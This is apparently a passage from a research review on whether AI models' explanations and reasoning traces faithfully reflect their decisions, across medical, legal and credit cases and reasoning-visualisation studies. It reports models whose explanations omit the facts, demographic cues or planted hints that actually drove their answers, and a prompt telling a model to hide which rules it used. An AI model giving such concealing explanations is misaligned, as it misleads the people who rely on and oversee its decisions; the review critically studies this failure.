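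No solver checks the answers, although the name stands for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence". The system puts the rules into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. The prompt also instructs the model not to mention which rules it used. The rules may well improve the answers, but they give the reader no proof, and no better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an ordinary chain of thought would. A buyer should therefore ask whether a solver derived the result or only helped write the instructions.

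### Checking the translation

Since the solver can't correct the translation, researchers have tried to check it separately. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists common errors: a model may confuse "every" with "some", drop a "not", misuse "if", leave out a condition or add one that isn't in the text. Asking another language model to catch these errors works poorly on long sentences. On a set of 2,000 translations, half of them with one deliberate error, the best checking model accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but also half of the wrong ones.

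Clark and Katz use an English grammar that linguists wrote by hand. Their software works out every meaning the grammar allows for a sentence, then a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, could mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one, and the software accepts either. If it can't analyse the sentence fully, it abstains.

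The method made no mistakes on the 2,000 translations. Clark and Katz also used it to filter translations on three sets of artificial logic questions. The solver answered a question only if the method had approved the translation of every sentence in it.

| Question set | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% |

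Those results are impressive, but the main limitation is coverage, because one unapproved sentence leaves the whole question unanswered. The translations came from small models, so stronger ones might increase coverage. But the sentences were much simpler than those in a contract or a patient's notes, and Clark and Katz had to adapt the software to the conventions of each question set.

The method also wouldn't have helped the applicant whose brother stands surety, because it matches the terms in a formula to the words in the sentence and doesn't generally look for synonyms. If it could analyse the sentence, it would probably approve `stands_surety(brother, applicant)` as an accurate translation, but it couldn't approve `guarantor(brother, applicant)`, which the policy requires. The fact that the bank treats the two terms as equivalent isn't in the sentence. Someone would have to add it as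 a rule, or decide how far to trust a language model to supply it.

### Terms such as "reasonable"

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, use a solver to check the reasons that California counties give when they approve or stop food benefits. They took 50 real hearing decisions and created violations by reversing the outcome without changing the stated reason, so that a letter might approve benefits because the person's income was too high. The solver classified about 98% of the original and reversed versions correctly, but a careful clerk would also notice such contradictions. Letters with the wrong income or a missed exception would be a better test. The method is also limited because some terms have no exact translation into logic.

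In one of their cases, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits in 2020 because his monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit that the solver used. Under the formal rule, anyone with an income above the limit is ineligible, so the proof takes one step. The difficulty lies in deciding what income to count. Unemployment benefit made up $1,950.30 of the total, and the man testified that it might end that month. Without it, his income would have been $728.11, below the limit.

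California's rules count only income that a person "reasonably anticipates". State guidance defines this as income that the person and the county consider "reasonably certain", which is also open-ended. The hearing upheld the county's decision. The important judgement was whether to count the unemployment benefit, and the county made it before the solver had a number to compare. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that symbolic rules can't fully capture such standards and discretion.

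Terms like these differ from ordinary ambiguities because nobody can list in advance everything that would make an income "reasonably certain". An example of an ordinary ambiguity is Ryanair's policy, which provides a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't specify whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. The airline can choose one of the two readings before anyone writes the rule.

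A programmer could replace such a term with a threshold, for example by counting any income that has arrived for three months in a row. The results would be consistent, but the program would apply a different rule from the one in the law and would treat a permanent job the same as a benefit about to expire. Alternatively, the language model could judge each case and record its conclusion as a fact, such as `reasonably_certain(unemployment_benefit)`. This is riskier than it looks because the fact would appear in the proof beside the income figures as if it were equally solid, and the only explanation for it would be whatever the model wrote.

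A safer design would leave the judgement to a named official, who enters the conclusion and the reason for it. The proof could then mark that line as a judgement, so the man in San Diego would know which line to challenge and whom to ask.

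## Tests of explanations on medical, legal and credit cases

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics problems, film reviews or general exam questions. Researchers have also tested explanations on patients' cases, court judgments and loan records, without involving a human decision-maker. Medicine has the most direct tests. The evidence looks thinnest in law. In the most detailed legal study, one expert assessed highlights from ten cases, and the model tested can't write out any reasoning.

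Many of these studies compare a trace with an expert's reasons or with a second explanation method. Agreement with an expert shows that a trace is plausible, but not that it is faithful. Disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be.

### How medical models reason

*Critique of impure reason*, a review in the journal eLife, found few studies that examine how medical language models reach their answers rather than how often they are right. It describes four kinds of evaluation: marking the final answer, grading the written reasoning, inspecting internal signals such as saliency scores, and questioning the model interactively. Marking the answer is fast and easy to repeat, which is probably why it is so common.

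The review isn't consistent about what counts as an explanation. Its table of 20 methods lists five models as having "built-in interpretability" because they output their reasoning. But the review cites a study in which clinicians checked DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions and found cases where the reasoning supported one option but the model chose another.

Clinicians can grade a model's reasoning with rubrics designed for human doctors' notes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that good documentation doesn't prove that the reasoning written down is what led the model to its answer.

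### Removing facts from a patient's case

A more direct approach is to remove a fact from the case and check whether the explanation gave that fact its proper weight. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this as follows:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the facts in the case, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrites the case with one fact missing.
2. The model being tested answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
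3. The researchers measure how much the removal changes the answers, and how often the explanations present the fact as a reason.
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements across the facts in a case, so 1 is the best possible score.

They measure the change in the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ p′(y) ln [p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y for the original case, and p′(y) is its probability after the removal. If removing a fact changes a model's choices from 80% A and 20% B to 40% A and 60% B, the effect is 0.38.

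The test used 30 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With so few cases, the estimates are rough. The 90% intervals are 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

The individual cases are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. She is alert on arrival, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The task is to identify the best long-term treatment. The table shows three of these facts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

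| Fact | Effect of removing it | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

These explanations never mentioned the most influential fact, so a doctor who read them would think the decision rested on the vital signs and the refusal.

A weakness of the overall score is that it ignores how large the effects are, because it standardises them within each case. For GPT-4o, removing any of these three facts had an effect of only 0.02 to 0.04. Differences that small can count as much towards GPT-4o's score as much larger ones count towards Claude's.

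Matton and colleagues only removed medical facts, rather than changing them, because the significance of a change is often hard to judge. In a separate hiring example, they could swap details without this problem. GPT-3.5 preferred the female applicant for a nursing job 74% of the time. When they swapped only the two applicants' genders, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

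### A larger test with simpler deletions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, including MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

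They conclude that models often cite reasons that had no causal role. But as in other deletion tests, a model may have used a fact and still give the same answer after the fact is removed, and exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

Surprisingly, the cited concepts seemed to matter less when the answer was right. Deletions changed 21% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach right answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that models are less sure of the answers they get wrong. Even with nothing deleted, the least consistent model repeated its answer only 73% of the time, and the most consistent 96%. An uncertain model will sometimes change its answer when asked the same question again, and this test would count the change as evidence that the deleted concept mattered. That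 would also explain why the score was lower for questions that a model answered more consistently (rank correlation −0.47).

The study's worked example also raises doubt about its deletion test. In it, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The study counts both as causal because deleting them changed the answer. But the model inferred both concepts, and the only related text in the printed case is an answer option about low parathyroid hormone, which the model chose. It is unclear what the software deleted, and if it removed the chosen option, the answer had to change.

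According to the study, agreement between models is also not a good reason to trust them. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3–14%. Low overlap between two models is therefore weak evidence that they reason differently. Some of the mismatch may come from different names for the same finding.

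### Newer commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. About 10% of the redactions changed the answer.

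Afolabi and colleagues describe this as removing a step of the chain of thought, but they removed part of the question. The test therefore shows whether the model needed the quoted fact, not whether it needed the written step. The objection about overlapping clues applies here too.

They also report that redactions helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign of rationalisation after the fact. This is misleading because they compare the share of wrong answers that redaction corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled. For GPT-5, the published figures imply that redaction corrected the answer about a third of the time when it was wrong and spoiled it about 5% of the time when it was right. But GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, and its average accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Asking again without any redaction might also have corrected some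 of the eight. For the other two models, the difference between the shares was within the margin of error.

The study's hint test gives clearer results. When the researchers added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. In these cases, the hint appeared in 51% of Claude's explanations but almost never in GPT-5's or Gemini's. A hint this blunt resembles an instruction, so the rates may not apply to a referral letter that mentions a colleague's mistaken suspicion. Still, a doctor who read only the explanation would usually not have known that the hint had led to the answer.

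Putting the right answer in the same position in every example question misled models in 2023, but this cue had little effect on these three models.

Exam questions are also tidier than hospital records. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* examined small models on computational phenotyping, the task of identifying which patients have a given condition from their records. All of the models commonly gave incorrect and unfaithful explanations. The reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek, made many such errors, but its accuracy changed least when the researchers altered the prompt.

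### Age, sex and race

A patient's age, sex or race can be medically relevant, so a reviewer needs to know when it affected a recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether clinical answers stay the same when the researchers add a demographic description to the question. It doesn't measure whether the explanations mention the effect, so it can reveal a biased model but not a misleading explanation.

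*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to have biases, which could support a better test. One model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, whatever the clinical evidence. Another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third tends to recommend low-intensity medication or doses for Asian patients. The researchers know the cause in advance, so they don't have to infer it from deletions. If the third model justified an Asian patient's low dose by citing kidney function, without mentioning race, the explanation would be clearly unfaithful.

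### Comparing models with radiologists

A model's reasoning can also be compared with a clinician's. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected 103,592 spoken chains of reasoning on 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who used a cursor to trace the areas they were looking at as they spoke. In a blinded comparison, experts judged the human reasoning more accurate than that of leading models and better tied to the right parts of the image.

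The cursor traces record what a radiologist chose to point at. They don't capture quick, partly unconscious eye movements, as eye-tracking does. But eye-tracking needs special hardware, so earlier datasets covered only a few readers at single institutions.

Doctors' reasoning also varies too much to serve as a simple answer key. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the report originally written for each X-ray. Readings scored 29.4% when they referred to the patient's history and 24.9% when they didn't. But the original report was one radiologist's opinion, so a model that disagrees with it may be agreeing with several other radiologists.

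Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which leading models achieved high benchmark scores without receiving any image. Such a model could describe a shadow in the lower left lung, just as a radiologist would, without having used the X-ray. A hospital could test for this by removing the image or covering the lower left lung and checking whether the answer changes.

### Highlights in human rights cases

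Legal researchers have mostly compared saliency maps with passages that experts consider decisive. Many use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts in numbered paragraphs before the legal reasoning. A model reads the facts and predicts whether the Court found a violation. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) trained models to pick out the paragraphs that justify the prediction, and compared their choices with paragraphs that legal experts had marked.

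*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) made a similar comparison using integrated gradients. The researchers turned the word scores into a score for each paragraph, setting negative word scores to zero. They then selected the highest-scoring paragraphs, taking as many as the experts had marked, and calculated the share that the experts had also marked. If experts marked four paragraphs out of 30 and two of them were in the model's top four, the score would be 0.5, compared with about 0.13 for a random choice.

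After a low score on this test, a lawyer would want to discard the saliency map if the integrated gradients were wrong about what the model used. But the gradients may be correct and the model may have used something no lawyer would, in which case the lawyer would want to discard the model.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tried to separate these by combining deletion tests with expert judgment. They used LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 model that sorts legal texts into categories without writing explanations. It had an F1 score of 0.77 on a new, balanced set of 3,146 cases.

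They focused on two methods that highlight passages instead of single words. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed. ISR tries several existing scoring methods on each case and keeps the highlight that most affects the prediction. They rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the table so that higher is better for both.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 using only the highlighted text |
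|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

For the expert assessment, one lawyer marked the important passages in ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. A second lawyer saw only the passages selected by the first lawyer, MaRC and ISR, and judged whether each selection supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to reach one. MaRC's selections met neither criterion in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine.

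Many of the highlights were unreadable. In a case about the ownership of a Moscow flat, ISR selected fragments such as "gift . b . annulment" and "000 . 8 . on 28". The first lawyer chose whole paragraphs that kept the sequence of events intact. The lawyer's highlights contained 3,959 tokens in total and MaRC's contained 5,183, so lack of space doesn't explain the unreadable highlights.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ from those of legal experts despite strong faithfulness scores. They may be right, in which case the highlights were useful because they exposed a model that nobody should rely on. But MaRC scores high partly because it searches for highlights that do well on the same two properties the test measures. When the model had to predict the outcome from MaRC's highlights alone, it did only slightly better than with random text. Another test, which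 removes the highlighted words and retrains the model, didn't rank either method first. So the fragments may show what LEGAL-BERT relied on, or they may be odd strings of text that happen to change its output.

Labelling errors can also make a model's reasons look strange. Namazov and colleagues found that, in a 2019 dataset, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations were labelled correctly. In most of the others, the Court had ruled the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. A model trained on those labels could learn to recognise inadmissible complaints, and its highlights would then puzzle a lawyer looking for signs of a violation.

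Expert time is expensive, so the study also tried three language models as substitutes for the second lawyer. The best agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.71, which is too uncertain to justify replacing the lawyer.

### Stated reasons for credit decisions

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated reasons with SHAP scores in finance. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay their loans, and which finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences expire. The researchers also asked each model whether each feature, such as income, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact.

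The SHAP answer for each feature depends on whether its SHAP score tended to rise or fall as the feature increased, across 250 cases in each dataset. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. The table shows for how many features the model's answer matched the SHAP answer when the model also had to give a brief reason; guessing would match about a third.

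| Model | Bankruptcy | Loans | Licences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 29% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models can't identify how a feature affects their own predictions. They suspect the models respond to words in feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest hiding the names to test this.

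The mismatch has other possible causes. The prompt was about a feature's impact "on the classification task", so an answer of "positive" could mean that the feature would help with the task. The prompt also wasn't about any particular applicant, so the answers are general claims about features, not explanations of decisions. The SHAP scores may also be wrong. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments on GPT-2, SHAP scores showed almost nothing about the direction of a feature's effect.

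The researchers could settle the question more directly by changing the files. For example, they could raise each applicant's debts by 10%, run the model again and see whether its estimate rises or falls. Changing each of the 12 loan features once in 250 files would take 3,000 extra runs. SHAP needed about 440 runs per loan, or 110,000 in total.

The models were also poor at the task itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their scores for loans ranged from 0.59 to 0.67, and two did worse than guessing on licences. A bank would be unlikely to use any of them this way, so the results are weak evidence of how well a more capable model would explain its decisions.

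AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, report similar mismatches for three models on records from the lending platform LendingClub. They asked for general views of each feature and for an explanation of each loan's estimate, which is closer to what a loan officer would see. They removed the borrowers' addresses to stop the models from using geography. This made the comparison with a conventional credit model fairer, but it meant they could not test whether an explanation would hide the influence of an address.

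Both studies also compared the language models' SHAP scores with those of LightGBM, a standard program that learns decision trees from past cases. In the first study, the scores agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 55–60% of the time. This suggests that the language models weigh the features differently from LightGBM, but it isn't evidence about whether their explanations are faithful.

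*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations of individual predictions. A predictor reads a model's explanation of one answer and guesses how the model will answer a slightly different question. The paper argues that explanations help with such guesses, but it also includes a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000. Its explanation cited occupation as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. The researchers then changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, while keeping the occupation the same. The predictor expected the same answer, but Claude reversed it.

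Because both details changed together, the example doesn't show which one mattered. It is also a single case chosen for being misleading, so it can't show how common such failures are. But a lender could run the same check on its own files, changing one detail at a time.

### Models trained to give explanations

Some developers train models specifically to explain their answers. Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Domaino1s*, built one model for stock predictions and another for legal questions. GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning for training, with ten steps for stocks, such as valuation, investor mood and risks, and four for law. When the trained model answers a question, the software calculates the perplexity of each step:

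perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the step and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. When a step's perplexity is too high, the software generates the step again, up to a set limit. If every attempt is too high, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. This favours steps to which the model assigns high probability, but those steps may be false or have no effect on the answer.

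Chu and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a model reasoned properly. Their measure, PROOF-Score, rates an explanation's completeness, safety and factual accuracy, but none of these shows whether the explanation is faithful. The same caution applies to the screen Rosales Sanabria (2026) developed in *Making AI risk decisions visible*, which shows insurance underwriters measurements of a model's reasoning quality.

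In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, a model had to predict Apple's share price after a bank downgraded the stock in September 2022 and the price fell by more than 5% in a day. The model's reasoning lists a difficult year and negative operational, strategic and market pressures, then concludes that the outlook is positive. The price rose on the next trading day, and Chu and colleagues present the answer as well supported. But most of the stated reasons suggest a fall, so an investor who read them would still not know why the model predicted a rise.

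## Pictures of reasoning and experiments with their readers

Reasoning models can write far more than a reviewer has time to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words, per mathematics question for one small DeepSeek model. Several research groups have therefore built software that turns a chain of thought into a diagram. A diagram may be easier to follow, but it can't reveal a cause that the text leaves out. Researchers have also tested whether such displays help readers catch wrong answers.

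### From text to picture

ReTrace works on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, in three stages:

1. The software splits the chain into numbered steps at the line breaks.
2. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups consecutive steps into phases, labels them and writes a short summary of each.
3. The software puts the original text back under the labels and draws the result.

There are four phases, which come from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 by Marjanović and colleagues. For the loan refusal, the labelled steps might look like this:

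| Step | What the model wrote | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need to decide whether the policy allows this loan." | Problem definition |
| 2 | "1,800 is 45% of 4,000, and the limit is 40%." | First solution |
| 3 | "There is no guarantor, so the answer is decline." | First solution |
| 4 | "Wait, let me check. 40% of 4,000 is 1,600." | Checking |
| 5 | "1,800 is more than 1,600, so that holds." | Checking |
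| 6 | "Decline." | Final answer |

ReTrace can draw these steps in two ways. One is a timeline in which the phases run from left to right and their widths depend on the number of steps, so checking would take up a third of this timeline. The other shows each phase as a box, which the reader can open to see smaller boxes and then the original text. All the boxes start at the same size, so a phase with two steps looks as important as one with fifty.

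Other diagrams show which steps depend on which. In a graph of the loan refusal, arrows would run from "1,800" and "4,000" to "45%", and from "over the limit" and "no guarantor" to "decline". A tree suits methods in which the model tries several continuations and follows the most promising one. In *ReasonGraph*, Li, Shareghi and Collier (2025) describe a web tool that draws both single chains and trees and works with more than fifty models. They report that it parses the models' output reliably, but a correctly parsed chain may still not match the model's internal process, and Felder and colleagues don't claim that chains do.

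Most of these pictures also don't show how important each step was to the answer. In two of the three chains that Felder and colleagues showed to readers, 65% and 88% of the steps were checking. Those steps would fill most of the timeline even if none of them could have changed the answer.

### Mistakes in the labels

The labelling model can make mistakes too, and a reader who looks only at the labels won't notice them. Felder and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. Gemini labelled the calculations of how much she and her family already have "Define Goal", which is meant for steps that state what the answer should be. It also labelled some of the rechecks "Correction", although DeepSeek-R1 got $5 every time. ReTrace has a more suitable label, "Re-examine", for rechecking that makes no progress.

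The second mistake would matter more in a bank or hospital, because someone who sees "Correction" on a timeline will probably think the model caught its own error. ReTrace's software checks the format of the labels, but this check can't detect a wrong label. Readers can open the original text in a few clicks, but they use the summaries to avoid reading it.

A second model can also rewrite the reasoning completely. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used two shortened versions of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro because the original was too long for participants to read. For the longer version, the researchers asked a model for three alternative reasons for the decision, written in the first person as if it were thinking them through in the moment. Showing reasoning increased trust in the AI but crowded out participants' unique knowledge. For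 example, a loan officer who knows that the applicant's brother has guaranteed loans before might give that less weight after reading three fluent reasons to refuse. Because the text was written to sound like live reasoning, the result is about plausible traces, whether or not they are faithful.

### Mapping steps by their distance from each answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, don't need a labelling model. They place each step on a map according to how close the model is to each possible answer at that point. The distance is the perplexity of the answer option, the same measure that Chu and colleagues applied to reasoning steps. For a one-token option, it is 1 divided by the option's probability. The software then divides the distances by their total. In this invented example, each option is a single token:

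| Option | Probability after step 1 | Distance | Share of total | Probability after step 3 | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 0.49 |
| Decline | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Refer to a manager | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 0.49 |

After step 1 the model is almost equally close to approving and declining, and by step 3 it is very close to declining. To draw many chains on one map, the software uses t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers near each other. Darker areas of the map contain more steps.

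On 50 algebra problems, chains that ended in a wrong answer usually settled on it early, with one prompting method after only 20–40% of the steps. Chains that ended in the right answer mostly settled in the last fifth of the steps. However, prompting methods whose correct chains settled faster were more accurate overall, so a reviewer may not be able to treat early settling as a sign of error.

This picture comes closer than the others to showing which text changed the answer, because it records what the model would answer at each point. It requires multiple-choice questions and a model whose probabilities are available. It would suit an auditor looking for patterns in thousands of decisions, but for a single loan file the table above is easier to read than a map.

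### Editing the reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) introduced Hippo, which displays a model's reasoning steps and lets the user control them before the final answer. A loan officer could correct "There is no guarantor" and see whether the decision changes. The edit may make the original sentence seem more important than it was, as in Jia and Mu's experiments with inserted errors.

Sixteen people from a range of occupations tried Hippo and reported feeling more in control than with a baseline system. That is a good reason to develop the idea, but feeling more in control does not necessarily mean making better decisions.

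### Easier to read, but no better at judging the answer

Felder and colleagues tested ReTrace with 18 people. Each person read three chains of reasoning, one as plain text, one as a timeline and one as nested boxes. Participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either drawing, compared with 1 for plain text. Participants also estimated how much of a chain was checking much more accurately with the drawings, but this is weak evidence of understanding because the drawings showed that share. All but one participant preferred a drawing to the text.

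The drawings didn't help participants judge whether the answer was right. Of 18 participants, 17 judged it correctly with plain text and with the boxes, and 16 did with the timeline. The problems were easy, such as adding up the hair clips someone sold in April and May, so there was almost no room for improvement. A harder test would need solutions with errors that readers often miss.

### Interactive graphs against plain text

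In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

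| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The abstract calls the first column of results an error detection rate, but the column also includes students' judgments of the correct solution. Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The interactive formats could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, since a student can't find the faulty step by rejecting everything. On that measure, students scored 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text.

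It isn't clear that the benefit comes from the graph itself. The differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant, and all three had a summary of the problem beside the solution and a separate colour for each variable, which the plain text lacked. Interactive text probably provides much of the benefit.

Two details call for some caution. The study reports identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, although the separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures. Also, a language model built each screen from data that tagged the faulty step, so it could have made the error slightly easier to see in some formats without anyone intending it.

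### Plans, subproblems and simple chains

A newer study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), found that extra structure can make checking worse. The researchers tested six text formats, all generated by GPT-5, on 50 participants. The problems covered school mathematics, logic, and factual questions that require combining several documents. The researchers kept only 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the solutions.

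| What the reader sees | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One chain, with the agreement among five samples | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

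Participants liked plans best but were better at checking simple chains. More of them chose subproblems than any other format as the best for critical evaluation, but that format produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates come from very few judgements. Each participant checked one problem in each format, and some of those versions contained errors. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 judgements, a difference of three. The gap in finding errors is larger and more convincing for plans and templates. There is almost no gap for subproblems, so the study doesn't show that breaking a problem down hides errors.

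The participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a chain's text gives little indication of which steps mattered.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies tested different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how the screen presented it. Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 in six different ways, so the reasoning itself varied in wording, length and detail. A plan might be harder to check because the reader has to compare it with its execution, or just because GPT-5 wrote more text. None of the formats in the newer study was a graph or had colours or controls.

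The first study used nine types of error, and its students knew after a few solutions that most were wrong. The second study used only two types and mixed in more correct solutions, so it could measure false alarms.

The most important difference between the studies may be how hard the plain version was to check. Readers identified the faulty step in 66.1% of cases with plain text in the first study, and in 95.5% with simple chains in the second. The second study therefore left little room for a new format to do better. Graphs might help when the reasoning is long or the error is subtle, and be unnecessary when the reasoning is short.

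A single experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show readers the same chain, with the same error, as plain text, as text with colours and controls, as a still graph, and as a graph with colours and controls. *Graphionale* (2026) offers a useful way to keep the content equal, which is to have a language model write the text version from an argument map. If readers did as well with the interactive text as with the interactive graph, a bank could do without graphs. If they did better with the still graph than with plain text, that would suggest the arrows help.

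Half of the solutions should be correct, and researchers should report errors found and false alarms separately. Suppose 50 of 100 loan assessments contain an error. With format A, reviewers flag 40 of the faulty assessments and 10 of the sound ones. With format B, they flag 45 faulty and 25 sound ones. Reviewers catch more errors with format B, but only 64% of their flags are right, compared with 80% with format A. The better choice depends on how serious a missed error is and how long it takes to investigate a false alarm.

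### Summaries and full chains

These studies told people to look for mistakes in the reasoning they were given. In ordinary use, people ask a model for help with their own task and may not be looking for mistakes. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied this with 559 people, who solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and could chat with a model as much as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the models alone scored 5 out of 10.

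| | Answer only | Summary with the answer | Full chain before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Minutes taken | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Summaries raised trust but not scores. This comparison is the most reliable in the study because GPT-5 gave the answers in both groups. Participants who saw reasoning took longer, but they spent some of the extra time answering additional questions about the reasoning rather than reading it.

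The lower score with full chains is harder to interpret. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the group that saw full chains used gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but participants could ask follow-up questions, and gpt-oss-20b may have answered those less well. This group also had to press a button to see the final answer, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped by giving people time to think first. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effects of the button, the model and the length of the text.

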